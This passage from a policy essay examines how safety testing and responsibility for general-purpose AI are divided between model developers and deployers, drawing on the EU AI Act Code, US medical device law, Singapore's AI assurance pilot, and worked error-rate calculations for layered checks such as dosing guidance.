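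These requirements closely resemble the car industry's procedure, in which the motor's supplier gives its assumptions to the carmaker and the carmaker has to check them. The AI developer, however, reports its assumptions to a regulator, which doesn't build the applications. The AI Act separately requires developers to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits. But only developers sign the Code, so it doesn't commit deployers to check whether the developer's assumptions are true.

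### Medical devices in the United States

American law on medical devices relies even more on what a company intends. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats a product as a device if, among other things, its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration can infer this intent from the company's claims, the product's design and how the company distributes it. A chatbot sold as a way to find out whether a child's fever is dangerous is probably a medical device, but if the company sells it as a general assistant and makes no medical claims, it can stay outside device law even though parents ask it the same question.

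Regulation also depends on who uses the software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation, provided that they can review the basis for the advice instead of mainly relying on it. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. A tool that recommends a dose to a pharmacist may therefore be exempt, while one that recommends the same dose to a parent is not. The distinction is sensible because the pharmacist is more likely to notice a mistake.

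Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that doesn't exclude high-risk uses becomes responsible for them, whereas under American device law, a company that makes no medical claims generally avoids responsibility for medical uses. Both rules give companies a reason to word their advertising carefully, but changing the wording doesn't change the answers users receive.

In Europe, too, a wrong dose from a general chatbot could fall outside the regulatory categories. It isn't one of the four risks named in the Code, and everyday health questions are not among the main areas on the Act's high-risk list. European medical device law also depends on what the manufacturer intends. Developers that follow the Code must look for other risks to public health, but only those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also misstate a dose.

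### How seventeen deployers tested their applications

The division of work depends on deployers doing their part. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) offers some evidence about this. The foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singapore government agency, paired 17 organisations with 16 firms that specialise in AI testing. Their applications came from about ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve were for staff and five for outside users. All but one were already in use, some by a limited group.

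The deployers cared about failures a developer could hardly have anticipated. Fourtitude, which was building a customer service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities there. The operator of Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. Changi General Hospital had an application that summarised medical reports, including colonoscopy reports. A wrong polyp count could make a colonoscopy summary useless, but a standard measure of summary quality might treat the count as just one fact among many.

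Ready-made benchmarks were little help in finding such failures. The testers used them mainly for general problems such as toxic content, and more often wrote test cases for the specific application or simulated unusual situations. This supports the argument for testing downstream, since much of what mattered to these organisations would not have appeared in a developer's results.

Finding or producing suitable test data was a problem for 13 of the 17. Many deployers and testers needed a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and medical staff and other experts had to help at every stage. Most used only a few hundred test cases. By the rule of three, a tool that passes 300 cases without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%, which is far too high for a tool that gives doses.

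Even specialists can get these numbers wrong. In an article in the foundation's report, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. If the trials are independent, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

The pilot can't show how safe the applications were, because the organisers chose not to ask for the test results. It is also weak evidence about ordinary deployers, because the participating deployers volunteered and each had a specialist firm to help. Singapore has since published a testing kit based on the pilot, but EDB, the country's economic development agency, describes it as voluntary guidelines. A deployer may also not know that it has anything to test, as when police staff adopt AI tools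 unofficially.

### What each side cannot see

McDermid and colleagues point out that downstream safety requires engineers to see how a product works. A carmaker can take a motor apart, but a deployer that pays to use a model on the developer's computers usually sees only its inputs and outputs. It can't switch off the model's built-in safeguards to test how the model behaves without them. The Code asks developers to let some independent evaluators examine versions with the fewest safeguards, but this is for studying systemic risks, not for testing a deployer's product. If the developer updates the model, the deployer's earlier results may no longer apply.

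Deployers can at least look inside their own applications. At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm compared the model's final recommendations with a doctor's. It also checked the facts that the model had extracted from the medical reports, then worked out what the official guidelines would recommend from those facts. If a recommendation was wrong, these checks could help show whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guidelines. In five of the 17 cases, however, confidentiality, privacy or security limited testers' access to data, the instructions given to the model or even the application itself.

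Developers can study the model as closely as they like, but may not know what a customer has built with it. The Code's rule about matching existing applications covers only those the developer knows about. This gives developers a small incentive not to ask customers about their applications, because the answers may give them more to test. A deployer may also want to keep its plans from a developer that could become a competitor.

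Some risks are invisible to both developers and deployers. Suppose airlines, railways and ferry companies all use the same model in their booking systems. Each may have tested its own system and made sensible plans for an outage, perhaps by sending passengers to one of the others. If a faulty update stops all the systems at once, none of those plans will work. McDermid and colleagues use a simultaneous failure of booking systems as an example of what a national AI regulator could look for. Existing regulators, such as those for shipping, would continue to deal with AI in their own industries, which they understand, but they usually have no power to act on wider risks.

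### Products with no separate deployer

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are among the most widely used applications of general-purpose models, and each is deployed by its developer. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that one organisation often has both roles and must then evaluate both capabilities and human interaction. Responsibility is clear in such cases, but the task is still as large, because the developer of a general chatbot has to do the downstream testing for recipes, tax returns, grief and children's medicines without a specialised deployer for any of them.

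In a sense, the tired parent is the deployer, because the parent decides to use a general chatbot as a dosing guide. A company making the same decision could run a trial and hire a pharmacist, but the parent can do neither. The AI Act doesn't count private users as deployers, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to evaluate anything.

European law simplifies supervision. According to Cooley, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except in some fields such as policing and finance. A single regulator can therefore examine both the model and the chatbot built on it. It could ask the company to treat the most common or dangerous uses as separate products, each with its own tests and error limit, so that the company could no longer hide a poor result for health behind a good one for writing. The company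 would still have to identify those uses from its records or by imagining them, which is difficult.

### How much error is acceptable

A developer can't set one error limit for every application. Safety engineers may require fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations, whereas some attacks on language models succeed tens of times in every hundred attempts. McDermid and colleagues observe that this rate seems very far from acceptable, but that whether it is acceptable depends on the context. Tricking a model into writing a rude poem is a nuisance, but an attack on a model that controls a syringe pump could kill someone.

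The developer can still measure an error rate and leave the deployer to work out whether it is low enough. If a model makes mistakes at rate e, and the checks around it catch a share k of them, the rate at which mistakes get through is:

e × (1 − k)

Suppose a model misstates 2% of doses, or 2,000 in every 100,000. A novelist who wants a plausible detail for a hospital scene needs no checks. A pharmacy might allow no more than one wrong dose in 100,000 to reach a patient, so its checks would have to catch at least 99.95% of the mistakes.

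No single check is likely to be that good, so engineers would use several. If each catches 95% of the mistakes that reach it, the first lets through 100 mistakes per 100,000 answers, the second 5 and the third 0.25. The pharmacy would meet its limit even though neither the model nor any single check is very reliable.

This calculation assumes that the checks fail for different reasons. If the second and third checks use the same AI model as the first, they may miss the same 100 mistakes, leaving the pharmacy with 100 times as many as it allows. McDermid and colleagues warn that even different models will probably share weaknesses if they learned from the same data. A pharmacist or a simple program with a table of maximum doses would probably add more protection than another chatbot.

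The deployer also needs the error rate for its own users. If the developer measured a 2% error rate on adults' doses but the rate for children's doses is 10%, the same three checks would let through 1.25 wrong doses in every 100,000, just above the pharmacy's limit. The checks might miss even more if children's doses are also harder to check.

The formula doesn't determine where the pharmacy should set its limit. In the Singapore pilot, deployers decided which risks mattered most to them. Under the Code, developers choose their own criteria for accepting systemic risks and submit their justification to the AI Office. Both arrangements let a company that profits from a product help decide how much harm is tolerable. Industries with their own safety regulators have an outside check on such decisions. But when a lonely person turns to a general chatbot for company, its maker has often decided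 alone what rate of bad answers is acceptable.
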